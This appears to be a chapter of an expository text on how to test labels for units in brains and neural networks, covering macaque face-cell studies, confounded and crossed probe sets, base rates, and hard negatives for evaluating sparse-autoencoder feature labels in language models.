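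A cell's average response to objects can be low even if some objects excite it as much as faces do. Suppose a cell fires at 40 pulses per second to every face and every round object, and not at all to anything else. If a tenth of the objects are round, the cell scores 0.82 and passes easily. If half are round, it scores exactly 1/3 and fails. The older rule is vulnerable mainly to coverage bias, because one missing object can let a cell pass, while the newer rule, which uses the average, is also vulnerable to composition bias.

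*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* (2026) uses an even narrower comparison, counting a unit as face-selective if its response to faces is at least 130% of its response to houses. A unit that preferred any animal to any building by that margin would also pass. The criterion may be good enough for studying attention to faces and houses, but it gives little evidence of how the unit would respond to a dog or a clock.

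### Objects where a face should be

Brain scans of monkeys show several patches of inferotemporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded mainly from the middle patch (ML) in two macaques, and also from a more posterior patch in one of them, with about 30 responsive sites at each location. The ML sites responded roughly four times as strongly to faces as to other objects, and four to eight times as strongly to faces as to bodies, so on the usual tests they looked like face cells that responded little to bodies.

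Those tests show one isolated object at a time, centred on the cell's receptive field. Arcaro and colleagues used whole scenes instead. They showed a large photograph in many positions while the monkey looked at a fixed spot, so that each part of the scene fell on the receptive field in turn. This let them map which parts of the photograph activated the cells, and in ordinary scenes those parts were the faces.

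The researchers then used photographs in which an object, mask, basket or paper bag hid a person's face. ML cells still responded more to the place where the face should have been than to the rest of the picture. In a more direct test, the same object appeared twice in a scene, once above a body and once elsewhere. The copy above the body evoked a larger response in both monkeys, across 8 images for one and 15 for the other. In another test, non-face objects activated the cells only when a body was below them.

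Headless bodies gave a similar result. The researchers showed them at eight orientations and many positions, and the cells responded most strongly when the missing head would have fallen on the receptive field. Earlier experiments had placed headless bodies at the centre of the monkey's gaze, where the faces had been shown, so the body covered the receptive field and the place for the missing head fell outside it. Researchers can therefore show the right picture and still miss a response because they show it in the wrong position.

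The evidence comes from two monkeys and a few dozen images, and the main analyses average over all the sites in a patch. Some photographs may have shown a small part of the head or neck, although similar details elsewhere in the same pictures had little effect. In the posterior patch, the effects of masks and of objects above bodies were not statistically significant.

The cells also responded when the feet of a headless body fell on the receptive field, especially when the body was upside down. Arcaro and colleagues propose that the cells have learned from experience that a body usually has a face at one end. The response to a paper bag on someone's shoulders could support the face label, since it seems closer to the meaning of "face" than a response to two dark spots, but the response to feet weakens that argument.

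The same study found a similar association in AlexNet, the image classifier described earlier, which was not trained to name faces or people. In its later layers, pictures of faces and pictures of headless bodies produced similar activations. Untrained copies of the network did not show this, so ordinary exposure to photographs of people can be enough to link the two.

### Images evolved to excite face cells

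A cell that represented a category would respond to members of that category, however different they look, and not to things that merely look similar. Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* describes a hypothetical "tennis neuron" that would respond to a racket and a ball but not to a lemon. Face cells were known to respond to clocks and round fruit, but less than to faces. To refute the claim that these cells represent the category of faces, researchers needed an object that was clearly not a face but produced an equally strong response.

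In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues used a program that repeatedly adjusts generated pictures to increase a neuron's firing. Their main analysis used 39 images made this way for face cells and 47 for cells that preferred other objects. They counted a neuron as a face cell if its average response to faces was more than three times its average response to objects.

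The evolved images activated the face cells as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron's firing rate rose 26 pulses per second above baseline for human faces, fell 4 below baseline for objects, and rose 64 above baseline for its evolved images.

Volunteers then judged the images in six experiments. In one, they chose the best of five category names, in another, they said whether the image contained a face, and in a third, they rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5.

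| Images | Chose "face" when it was an option | Said there was a face | Faceness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 97% | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | Almost always | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 44% | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 27% | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | Almost never | 5% | 1.2 |

The second row, for faces redrawn by the generator, controls for style because the generator cannot produce realistic photographs. People still recognized the redrawn faces, so the generator's style explains only part of the low ratings for evolved images. When volunteers described the images evolved for face cells in one word, the most common answer was "monkey" (14% of answers), while "face" made up 4%. They also agreed much less about where the mouth was in these images than in photographs of faces.

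Some of the face cells' strongest firing was to evolved images with faceness ratings near the bottom of the scale. If the cells had been tested only with photographs, "looks like a face" would have seemed a good label. Across 131 natural images, the correlation between a face cell's firing and the faceness ratings averaged 0.44. Even among pictures of objects, the more a cell preferred faces, the better its firing matched the ratings.

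Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that are typical of faces but can also occur in things that are not faces. They acknowledge that they recorded the neurons in monkeys but had people judge the images, so a monkey might see a face where a person sees an abstract painting.

Their standard for a category cell is also very strict, since the cell must respond only to that category. A smoke alarm is still useful for detecting smoke even if steam can set it off. The evolved images show that "face" is a poor description of everything that can activate these cells, but they are much weaker evidence about how reliably the cells pick out faces among the things a monkey normally sees.

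### Predicting the preference for faces from other objects

If face cells respond to general visual features, their responses to chairs and teapots should reveal which features matter and predict how they respond to faces. Kasper Vinken and three colleagues tested this with hundreds of non-face objects in a 2023 paper, *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. They described each picture by its features in an image network, then used regression to fit a weighted sum of those features to each cell's responses.

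The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in feature space along which its predicted response rises fastest. The researchers fitted the weights using only responses to non-face objects. When they applied these weights to faces, they could predict how strongly a cell preferred faces.

This result supports the domain-general view, which is that a face cell responds to faces by the same rule as to other objects, and responds strongly to faces because they lie far along the cell's axis. The face-specific view is that the cortex has processes that only faces engage. Its supporters point out that electrical stimulation of face patches distorts how faces look but not how other objects look. People are also better at telling apart noses or mouths when they see them in a whole, upright face.

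In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) tested face cells on objects in which people see a face that isn't there. They recorded from 371 sites in the central and anterior inferotemporal cortex of eight macaques. They paired each of their 100 illusory faces with a picture of the same kind of object without the illusion.

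The study measured each site's preference for one kind of picture over another with $d'$, the difference between the site's mean responses to the two kinds, divided by a standard deviation that reflects how much its responses vary within each kind. Sites with a $d'$ above 1 for faces over objects counted as face sites. These sites also preferred illusory faces to the matching objects, but only weakly, with an average $d'$ of 0.30 in central cortex and 0.53 in anterior cortex.

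People's ratings of how easily they could see a face explained almost none of the differences in response among the illusory faces, about 0% in central and 2% in anterior sites. To find out what the cells were responding to, Sharma and colleagues cut the pictures into quarters and either shuffled the quarters or showed them one at a time. The table gives the share of the original $d'$ that remained for 34 of the pictures.

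| Pictures shown | People's ratings | Central face sites | Anterior face sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 15.4% | 37% | 57% |
| Only the quarters containing "eyes" | 15.5% | 75% | 78% |

An "eye" in these pictures might be a hole in a leather belt. When people saw the quarters containing the eyes separately, they gave them an average rating of 1.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the whole pictures. People therefore needed the arrangement to see a face, while the cells responded mostly to the parts. Shuffling also weakened the preference at sites that did not count as face sites, and in anterior cortex the drop was about as large as at face sites. Much of the loss was therefore not specific to face cells.

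The human ratings of the shuffled pictures come from the 11 of 100 volunteers who said they never mentally put the pieces back together. The other volunteers rated these pictures higher, so including them would narrow the gap between people and cells.

Sharma and colleagues also repeated Vinken's method, fitting the weights to 100 matching objects and 40 other non-faces. Predicted and actual preferences for illusory faces correlated at 0.71 in central and 0.76 in anterior cortex. The cells' responses to ordinary objects therefore contained most of the information needed to predict this preference.

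Tests with illusory faces may not show everything that face cells do with real ones. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports that face-like objects activate largely the same regions of the human brain as faces, but much more weakly. Earlier experiments found that face cells respond much less to images of real faces that have been cut into many small pieces and scrambled. The arrangement of the parts may matter more in a real face than in an object such as a belt.

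### Separate tuning for faces and for objects

An axis fitted to objects can correctly predict that a cell prefers faces and still be wrong about which faces it prefers. For *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face patches in three macaques to compare the cells' tuning to faces with their tuning to objects. The main experiment used 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects, each shown for 150 milliseconds.

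They described every picture by 60 numbers, calculated from the activations it produced in a late layer of AlexNet. The numbers are the picture's coordinates along principal components, the directions in which activations vary most across pictures. For each cell, they fitted one axis in this 60-dimensional space to the responses to objects and another to the responses to faces. If a cell encodes faces the same way as other objects, the two axes should match.

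Each cell's face axis and object axis did not match. Across 151 cells in the first monkey's ML patch, the correlation between the two axes' weights was only 0.16 for the first component and −0.07 for the second. The object axes mostly pointed towards the region of the space that contains faces, while the face axes pointed in many different directions. A cell's face axis could not predict its responses to objects, nor could its object axis predict its responses to faces.

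One cell's object axis and face axis pointed in opposite directions. The object axis explained 62% of the variance in the cell's responses to objects, and the face axis explained 54% of the variance in its responses to faces. Both fits were too good for the disagreement to come from one axis being mostly noise.

These fits used average firing between 50 and 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared. When Shi, Bi and colleagues repeated them in 20-millisecond windows, the face axis correlated positively with the object axis between about 50 and 100 milliseconds, and negatively after that. On the first two components, 62% of ML cells and 57% of cells in the anterior patch, AM, reversed their tuning to faces. The object axes stayed much the same.

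The cells also became tuned to new facial features. In the later window, for example, one cell's response varied with the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin. The researchers think the early response helps detect a face and the later one helps distinguish between faces.

To test this, the researchers used the recordings to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen. Later responses gave more accurate reconstructions than early ones when many cells were used, but early responses did better with only a few cells. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on later ones, which is strong evidence that the relationship between faces and firing had changed.

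The results describe 151 ML cells selected from 563 recorded units. The researchers kept only those that responded to the pictures, preferred faces and had two axes that could predict responses to new pictures. The minimum preference for faces was small, a peak $d'$ of 0.2. If responses to faces and objects followed bell curves of equal width, a cell at that minimum would respond more strongly to a random face than to a random object only 56% of the time. But the axes diverged most clearly in the cells with the strongest preference for faces, so weakly selective cells are unlikely to have caused the divergence.

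### Whether the fitting method could explain the difference

A cell may use a single code even if its two fitted axes differ. The 60 components leave out some information about the pictures, and an axis fitted to objects may predict the cell's responses to faces poorly because faces are unlike anything used in the fit.

Shi, Bi and colleagues checked for this using artificial units that should have only one axis. They took the 126 units in the same AlexNet layer that most preferred faces. Each unit's activation is close to a single weighted sum of the 60 components, because the components came from that layer's activations. The researchers ran the faces and objects through the network, fitted a face axis and an object axis to each unit, and compared the two as they had for the neurons. This time, the axes were correlated.

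The method could therefore find that the axes agreed when a unit really had only one. If the choice of pictures or the missing information had caused the mismatch in the monkeys' cells, it should have caused a similar mismatch in the AlexNet units.

The AlexNet units in this control respond almost linearly in this space, so the control does not rule out the possibility that a face cell follows one fixed but nonlinear rule. The $x^2$ unit described earlier has a slope of −1 on one range of inputs and +1 on another, although its rule never changes. A face cell with a similar rule could have opposite axes for objects and faces.

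The timing is the best evidence against that explanation. A fixed rule linking pictures to firing would give the same face axis at 90 milliseconds as at 130. The axis reversed between those times, even though it was fitted to the same faces.

The reversal also did not depend only on how strongly a cell fired. The average response to the 100 most effective objects was 1.29 times that to the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces caused a reversal. Pictures of animal bodies without faces evoked stronger responses than some faces but caused no reversal. Some degraded faces caused a reversal despite evoking fairly weak responses.

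### What remains of the face-cell label

After the study appeared, the neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari suggested in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the two theories described the same process at different times. He may be right, but the results of Vinken and of Shi, Bi and their colleagues could both be correct even if the neural code did not change over time.

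Suppose a cell's response depends on a picture's position along one axis, and all the faces lie further along it than the objects. The response rises with position among the objects and falls with position among the faces. The last two columns show the responses an experimenter would predict after fitting a straight line to only the objects or only the faces.

| Picture | Position | Actual response | Predicted from objects | Predicted from faces |
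|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Object B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Object C | 2 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Face A | 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Face B | 4 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Face C | 5 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

An experimenter who tested only objects would correctly predict that the cell responds more strongly to faces, with an average of 25 for faces and 10 for objects, but would rank the three faces in the wrong order. An experimenter who tested only faces would rank them correctly, but would wrongly predict a stronger response to every object than to any face. Each experimenter's line fits their own data perfectly, so testing more pictures of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

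Vinken and colleagues' main result concerned how much cells prefer faces to objects. The object axes in Shi, Bi and colleagues' experiment pointed towards faces, as that result requires. Their new finding is that, for most of the response, those axes do not describe how the cells distinguish one face from another.

The retests show that face cells also respond to things other than faces. Objects placed above a body can activate them, and so can evolved images that few people see as faces. The cells' responses to ordinary objects follow a pattern that helps predict their selectivity for faces. A researcher who labels such a cell "face" and treats its weaker responses as noise will miss this pattern.

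The average preference for faces remains when many kinds of object are tested. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* reports strong selectivity for faces in the human brain even when the test covers a broad range of categories. There is also now good evidence that these cells process faces in a way that they do not process other objects. Earlier retests had cast the most doubt on this part of the face-specific view.

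*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) adds new support for the domain-general view. Khosla and Wehbe trained networks from scratch to predict brain scans in the Natural Scenes Dataset from the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. They then retrained the networks without any pictures that contained people.

Network Dissection labelled each modelled voxel using a separate image collection that included people. "Head" was the top label for 2,192 voxels after normal training and for 1,935 after training without people. The median overlap score with "head" fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, so the match weakened but did not disappear. Removing animals from the training pictures as well gave similar results.

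Pictures without people can therefore be enough to learn most of the region's preference for heads, although discovering that preference still required heads in the pictures used for labelling. This doesn't conflict with the reversal in monkeys' cells, because a voxel combines the activity of many neurons and brain scans are far too slow to detect a change that takes 20 milliseconds.

The dispute also combines two questions, how face cells develop and what they do. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found that units that prefer faces emerge in networks trained on a broad range of natural images without category labels. Deleting the units that preferred a given category impaired recognition of some categories more than others. General-purpose learning can therefore produce specialized units, so evidence that face cells develop through such learning is not evidence against their having a specialized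 role.

It is still unclear how specific the switch is to faces. Many neurons outside the face patches showed a similar but usually weaker change for the kinds of picture they preferred. If this is common, the inferotemporal cortex may generally switch from broad categories to finer distinctions, with faces as the clearest case. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that the switch could instead reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience.

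Illusory faces could help settle this. They produced a weaker switch than real faces in Shi, Bi and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers did not know whether the monkeys saw the illusory ones as faces. The group hopes to train monkeys to report when they see a face. Doris Tsao, the study's senior author, predicts that the switch will occur whenever an observer sees an object as a face.

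## Choosing inputs that separate a category from its correlates

Members of a category nearly always share other properties, and a unit may respond to one of those instead of the category. Any label that names a category therefore needs a test that separates the two. Faces, for example, are rounder than teapots, have two dark spots above a third, and belong to living things. Researchers retested face cells with illusory faces to separate some of these properties.

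### Confounded and crossed sets

Two properties are confounded in a probe set if they occur together so often that we can't tell from the responses which one drives them. If every animal in the set is rounded and every other object is spiky, "animal" and "rounded" predict the same responses. No statistical method can distinguish between the two labels using those responses, and adding more pictures of the same kind won't help.

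Partial confounding is more common and can be nearly as misleading. Suppose a unit responds to every rounded picture and to nothing else. Two experimenters each test the label "animal" on 50 animals and 50 other objects.

| Probe set | Rounded animals | Spiky animals | Rounded objects | Spiky objects | Hit rate for "animal" | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 10% |
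| Crossed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

The first experimenter would probably accept the label, but the second would see that the unit responds to animals no more often than to anything else.

A crossed set contains every combination of the properties, ideally in equal numbers, so an experimenter can compare animals with objects of the same shape. If $r$ is the average response, with R or S for rounded or spiky and A or O for animal or object, then

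$$\text{category effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{RA} - r_{RO}) + (r_{SA} - r_{SO})\big],$$

$$\text{interaction} = (r_{RA} - r_{RO}) - (r_{SA} - r_{SO}).$$

A large interaction means that category affects the unit's response more for one shape than for the other. A unit that responds only to rounded animals has a category effect, but the interaction shows that "animal" is too broad a label for it.

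Crossing ten properties with two values each produces 1,024 combinations, some of which will be rare or bizarre. A crossed set also separates only the properties that the experimenter thought to cross. Because it makes unusual combinations common, it can't show how well a label would work on ordinary inputs.

### Simplifying an object until the response falls

Keiji Tanaka's reduction method doesn't require a list of properties. The experimenter shows a cell many objects, picks the one that produces the strongest response, and simplifies it step by step, keeping each simpler version if the cell still responds. The process ends when every further simplification lowers the response, and the remaining version is the cell's critical feature.

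Suppose the most effective object for a cell is an owl.

| Picture | Pulses per second |
|---|---|
| Photograph of an owl | 40 |
| Owl without colour or feather texture | 41 |
| Head only | 39 |
| Pale disc with two dark spots | 38 |
| Pale disc with one dark spot | 14 |
| Two dark spots without the disc | 9 |

A labeller who saw only the photograph might have written "owl" or "bird", but the reduction supports the label "two dark spots on a pale disc". Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, concluded that cells in area TE, part of the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, respond to moderately complex object features, and that nearby cells respond to similar features.

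The critical feature is enough to activate the cell, but it may not be the only thing that does. Suppose a cell responds fully to either red patches or stripes, and the experimenter starts with a red, striped fish. Removing the colour doesn't reduce the response because the stripes are still there, so the experimenter discards the colour and labels the cell "stripes". Removing the stripes first would have led to the label "red". Repeating the reduction in a different order and from several objects guards against this, but it doesn't correct coverage bias, since the starting objects still come from the original probe set.

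The method takes a lot of recording time in a brain but very little in a network. A researcher can delete words from a passage one at a time, in thousands of different orders, and record when the feature's activation falls.

### Animacy and shape in inferotemporal cortex

A dispute about how inferotemporal cortex is organized shows how much crossing a category with its correlates can matter. *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (Bao, Tsao and colleagues, 2020) ran 1,224 images through AlexNet, showing 51 objects from 24 viewpoints each. Of the two directions along which activations in a late layer varied most, one ran roughly from stubby to spiky objects and the other from animate to inanimate ones.

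In monkeys, cells clustered into four networks, each preferring a different part of this two-dimensional space, and the same map appeared at three successive stages of processing. On this account, face patches are the part of the map that responds to stubby, animate things, and body patches are the part that responds to spiky, animate ones.

The names of the directions depended partly on the images. When Bao and colleagues recomputed the space from a different set of 1,593 images, the preferred features were broadly similar, but the second direction now separated curved shapes from rectilinear ones and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate objects.

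The images also confounded category with shape. *Mapping object space dimensions* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2025) explains that faces appeared only in the stubby, animate quarter of the space, and bodies mostly in the spiky, animate quarter. A region that responded specifically to faces would therefore look like a region for stubby, animate things.

Yargholi and Op de Beeck (2023) built a set to separate the two. It had 52 pictures, 13 each of faces, bodies, manufactured objects and natural objects. Each category had six stubby pictures, six spiky ones and one in between. They measured shape as

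$$\text{aspect ratio} = \frac{P^2}{4\pi A},$$

where $P$ is the length of the outline and $A$ the area inside it. A circle scores 1, a square 1.27, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide 3.85.

The researchers scanned people's brains as they viewed these pictures. Object-selective areas strongly represented category and animacy, but shape had only small effects there. Early visual areas such as V1 represented shape more strongly. The researchers concluded that aspect ratio has no special role in the large-scale organization of human object-selective cortex.

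This is strong evidence against the map as an account of human cortex, but weaker evidence against it in monkeys, because faces and bodies alone can't explain the monkey results. Bao and colleagues had also scanned monkeys using silhouettes and invented objects. These pictures revealed the same four networks, even though the invented objects from the face quarter of the space did not look like real faces.

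Kidder and colleagues looked for an explanation in timing and the pictures. They showed 20 people the crossed set and silhouettes of the same pictures, at five pictures per second, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). They trained classifiers to identify each property from the recordings. The table gives the classifiers' approximate peak accuracy.

| Property | Chance | Full pictures | Silhouettes |
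|---|---|---|---|
| Stubby or spiky | 50% | 57% | 63% |
| Animate or inanimate | 50% | 61.5% | 56% |
| Which of four categories | 25% | 35.5% | 31% |

Removing the internal details from the pictures made shape easier to read from the recordings but made category harder to read. The monkeys had seen both silhouettes and detailed pictures, while the people in the scanner had seen only detailed pictures, which could explain part of the disagreement.

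Shape information also peaked earlier, at about 93 milliseconds, versus 118 for animacy and 125 for category. Brain scans are too slow to pick up such a brief signal well. But EEG can't locate signals precisely, and the early shape signal could come from V1, where Yargholi and Op de Beeck had already found shape information.

Better-matched pictures have since revealed a role for shape in human cortex. Xu and Chun (2025), in *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices*, compared spiky and stubby objects of similar meaning, such as a tripod and a camera. In 12 people, three areas on each side of the brain responded more strongly to the spiky objects, and no area responded more strongly to the stubby ones. The same areas responded more strongly to a crane than to a penguin, so the effect did not depend on animacy. Part of an area that researchers had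 identified by its response to bodies responded more strongly to spiky things whether or not they were bodies, so "body" would be the wrong label for that part.

*Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency in Shaping Animal and Tool Selectivity* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) also found robust category-selective responses using round and elongated examples of both animals and tools, matched for overall visual statistics. *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex* (Hu, Chun and Xu, 2026) describes some regions that prefer spiky objects regardless of animacy and others that prefer animate or inanimate objects regardless of shape. The human evidence therefore supports separate preferences for shape and animacy, but not the neat four-part map.

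"Animate" may be too broad a label for monkeys' neurons. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations* reports that when a program grouped objects by the neural responses they produced, most groups contained both animate and inanimate objects. A classifier could still tell animate from inanimate objects better than chance, even when visual similarity within each category was minimized. It seems to have succeeded because faces and four-limbed animals each formed a compact group, not because animate objects as a whole did.

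### People who look alike

Concept cells raise a similar problem. When a cell responds to two people, researchers have usually looked for an association between them, such as appearing in the same television series, but associated people may also look alike.

In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Of 1,577 neurons, 155 responded selectively to particular people, 53 of them to one person and 102 to several, with an average of about 2.5.

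The researchers measured resemblance with a network trained to recognize faces. They arranged the photographs on a two-dimensional map so that faces that produced similar activations in the network lay close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people who activated the neuron fell within a single region of the map.

The first test for selecting neurons had a 5% error rate, so as many as 79 neurons could have passed it by chance. But those neurons would respond to a random handful of people, so chance can't easily explain why 42 neurons responded to people who look alike.

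Resemblance and association were partly confounded. Five patients rated every pair of celebrities on both, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. The average was 0.52 among 40 people without electrodes. Cao and colleagues could classify 62 neurons by whether the people who activated them were unusually similar, unusually closely associated, or both.

| What the people had in common | Neurons |
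|---|---|
| Appearance only | 16 |
| Association only | 6 |
| Both | 21 |
| Neither | 19 |

The 21 neurons in the third row could have either kind of label. To help decide between them, a crossed set of inputs would include people who look alike but have no connection, and people who are closely associated but look different.

Responses to new faces are better evidence for the visual explanation. A neuron's region on the map predicted its responses to faces that were not used to find the region, including faces of people the patients didn't know. Patients have no associations with strangers, so only appearance could produce the responses to strangers' faces. The visual neurons also responded earlier than the neurons that followed associations, at 264 milliseconds compared with 387.

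De Falco and colleagues found that when two pictures activate the same unit, web pages often mention their subjects together, and that visual similarity did not explain this. Cao's group, which included De Falco, later used a web-based score and found no such relationship. The choice of pictures may explain the conflict, since an effect of association is hard to detect in a set with few strongly associated pairs.

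### How common the concept is

Even if the label names the right property, its score depends on how often that property occurs among the test inputs. If $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of inputs that contain the concept,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Take a feature with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Precision |
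|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |

If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, a million inputs contain 1,000 examples of it. The feature is active on 900 of those and on 9,990 of the other inputs. An auditor who tested the feature on a balanced set would expect nearly every activation to indicate the concept, but in use more than nine in ten would be false positives.

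To reach 90% precision for this concept, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is this low requires testing around 30,000 inputs without the concept and finding no false alarms. A test with 50 such inputs is far too small, because a feature with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 61% chance of producing no false alarms on them.

Some researchers have confirmed labels by hit rate alone. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) labelled neurons in a scene classifier, then tested each label on new pictures found by searching Google Images for it. A label passed if at least 80% of those pictures raised the neuron above 80% of its maximum activation.

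| Label | Pictures found with the label that activated the neuron | Pictures found with other labels that did |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 89% | 72% |
| Road | 100% | 74% |
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 89% | 16% |

All three labels passed, although only the last describes a reasonably selective neuron. On a set with equal numbers of building and non-building pictures, the "building" neuron would have a precision of 55%. The 72% figure makes this neuron look somewhat less selective than it is, since the other labels included "skyscraper" and "edifice", and many of those pictures must show buildings. In an earlier test, the label "building" had correctly sorted 99.7% of the pictures used to write it, but that test included only pictures that activated the neuron strongly or barely at all, and none in between.

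### Scores that don't change when the label gets worse

A good score for how well a label fits a neuron should fall when the label becomes less accurate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests this with two sanity checks. One unmarks a random half of the inputs marked as containing the concept, and the other marks extra inputs at random. Many common measures barely changed under at least one check.

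For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain a concept, and a unit is active on 90 of them and on 10 others. The first check leaves 50 marked inputs, and the second increases the number to 200.

| Measure | Original label | Half the marks removed | Marks doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
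| Intersection over union | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Detection score with random inactive inputs | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

A label that is too narrow can still have a high hit rate, and one that is too broad can still have high precision, but intersection over union falls in both cases.

The bottom row matters most for language models, because researchers use detection scores widely. Doubling the label's breadth lowers the score by only 0.01. The 100 wrongly marked inputs are scattered among 9,900 inactive ones, so a random sample of inactive inputs will contain hardly any of them. This is why a label like "Tom" can get a perfect score when the feature activates only on "Hello Tom".

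### Near misses and other hard negatives

Researchers can choose inactive inputs in several ways. Here are examples for a feature labelled "deception".

| Kind of input | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random inactive text | A soup recipe | The label has nothing to do with the feature |
| Near miss | A false statement made in good faith | The feature responds to falsehood |
| Minimal pair | "He said the shop was shut, knowing it was open", and the same sentence with "thinking it was" for "knowing it was open" | The feature ignores the speaker's intent |
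| Text that activates a similar feature | A passage about keeping a secret | The label fits a neighbouring feature equally well |

Writing a near miss requires thinking of a plausible alternative to the label. The two inputs in a minimal pair differ as little as possible, so few things could cause a difference in activation. Text that activates a similar feature is the easiest to collect in bulk, because a program can find it without anyone having to interpret either feature.

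Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a label's score falls when the inactive excerpts come from places where a feature with a similar direction is active, instead of being chosen at random. They took 100 random features from an autoencoder for each of eight language models. One model wrote a label for each feature from activating excerpts, and another judged whether the label fitted new excerpts from different articles. Both tests used the same activating excerpts.

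The score is the chance that the judging model rates a random activating excerpt above a random inactive one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Each cell gives two scores, the first with Qwen2.5-32B writing and Mistral Small judging, and the second with the roles reversed.

| Features from | Random inactive excerpts | Excerpts that activate a similar feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 / 0.714 | 0.677 / 0.672 |
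| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 / 0.764 | 0.670 / 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 / 0.783 | 0.675 / 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 / 0.777 | 0.675 / 0.675 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

The harder excerpts removed 30% to 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing. They also narrowed the differences between models, though only slightly when Mistral wrote the labels. With random excerpts, features from Gemma 2 9B looked clearly easier to describe than features from GPT-2, but the difference disappeared with harder excerpts.

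The choice of excerpts can reverse a conclusion. Delisle and Tan mainly propose removing one dominant direction from a model's activations before training the autoencoder. They tested whether this made the 100 features with the largest effect on GPT-2 easier to describe. With Mistral writing the labels, the average score rose from 0.665 to 0.715 on random excerpts but fell from 0.629 to 0.619 on harder excerpts. With Qwen writing them, the score rose on both sets. Reporting only the random excerpts would have made the improvement look more certain than it is.

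A label can score low on the harder excerpts because it is too broad or because the feature is inactive on some words that fit it. For example, the feature for words beginning with S is inactive on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. The judging model would correctly mark "short" as fitting the label, and the score would fall. A researcher has to read some of the failures to tell which problem caused them.

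Minimal pairs can also test what a feature does inside the model. Delisle and Tan changed the number of a sentence's subject, copied the new activations of five features into the model's run on the original sentence, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". As a control, they changed the number of a different noun, which should not affect the verb. An edit succeeded only if it passed both tests, so features that only track whether a plural noun is nearby would fail. In Gemma 2 2B, features chosen by their importance to the model succeeded on about 65% of sentences, and randomly chosen features succeeded on none.

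Judging how hard near misses are is easier when the right answer is known. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons to a language model, each of which produced certain words when a particular three-digit code appeared. The add-ons responded to 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and to 0.1% of prompts with other codes, but to 4.5% of prompts with near-miss codes. The false-alarm rate was therefore 45 times as high on near misses, even though training had included near misses to prevent this.

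### Near misses for image labels

Image networks can respond to correlates of a category that people overlook. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (a 2026 comparison) found that units selective for bodies depended heavily on visible limbs and exposed skin, while the corresponding human brain area responded in a more graded way. Images of people in heavy coats and of skin-coloured objects would test directly whether such units respond to bodies or to exposed skin.

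The human brain and deep networks may differ fairly generally in what drives their category selectivity. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex and deep neural networks*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) tried to predict how selectively each of hundreds of object categories engaged the brain and the networks. A few mostly semantic properties were enough for the brain, while the networks needed more properties, most of them visual. The brain data came from only three people, but the result suggests that a category name is more likely to stand in for some visual property when it is given to a unit in a network than to one in the brain.

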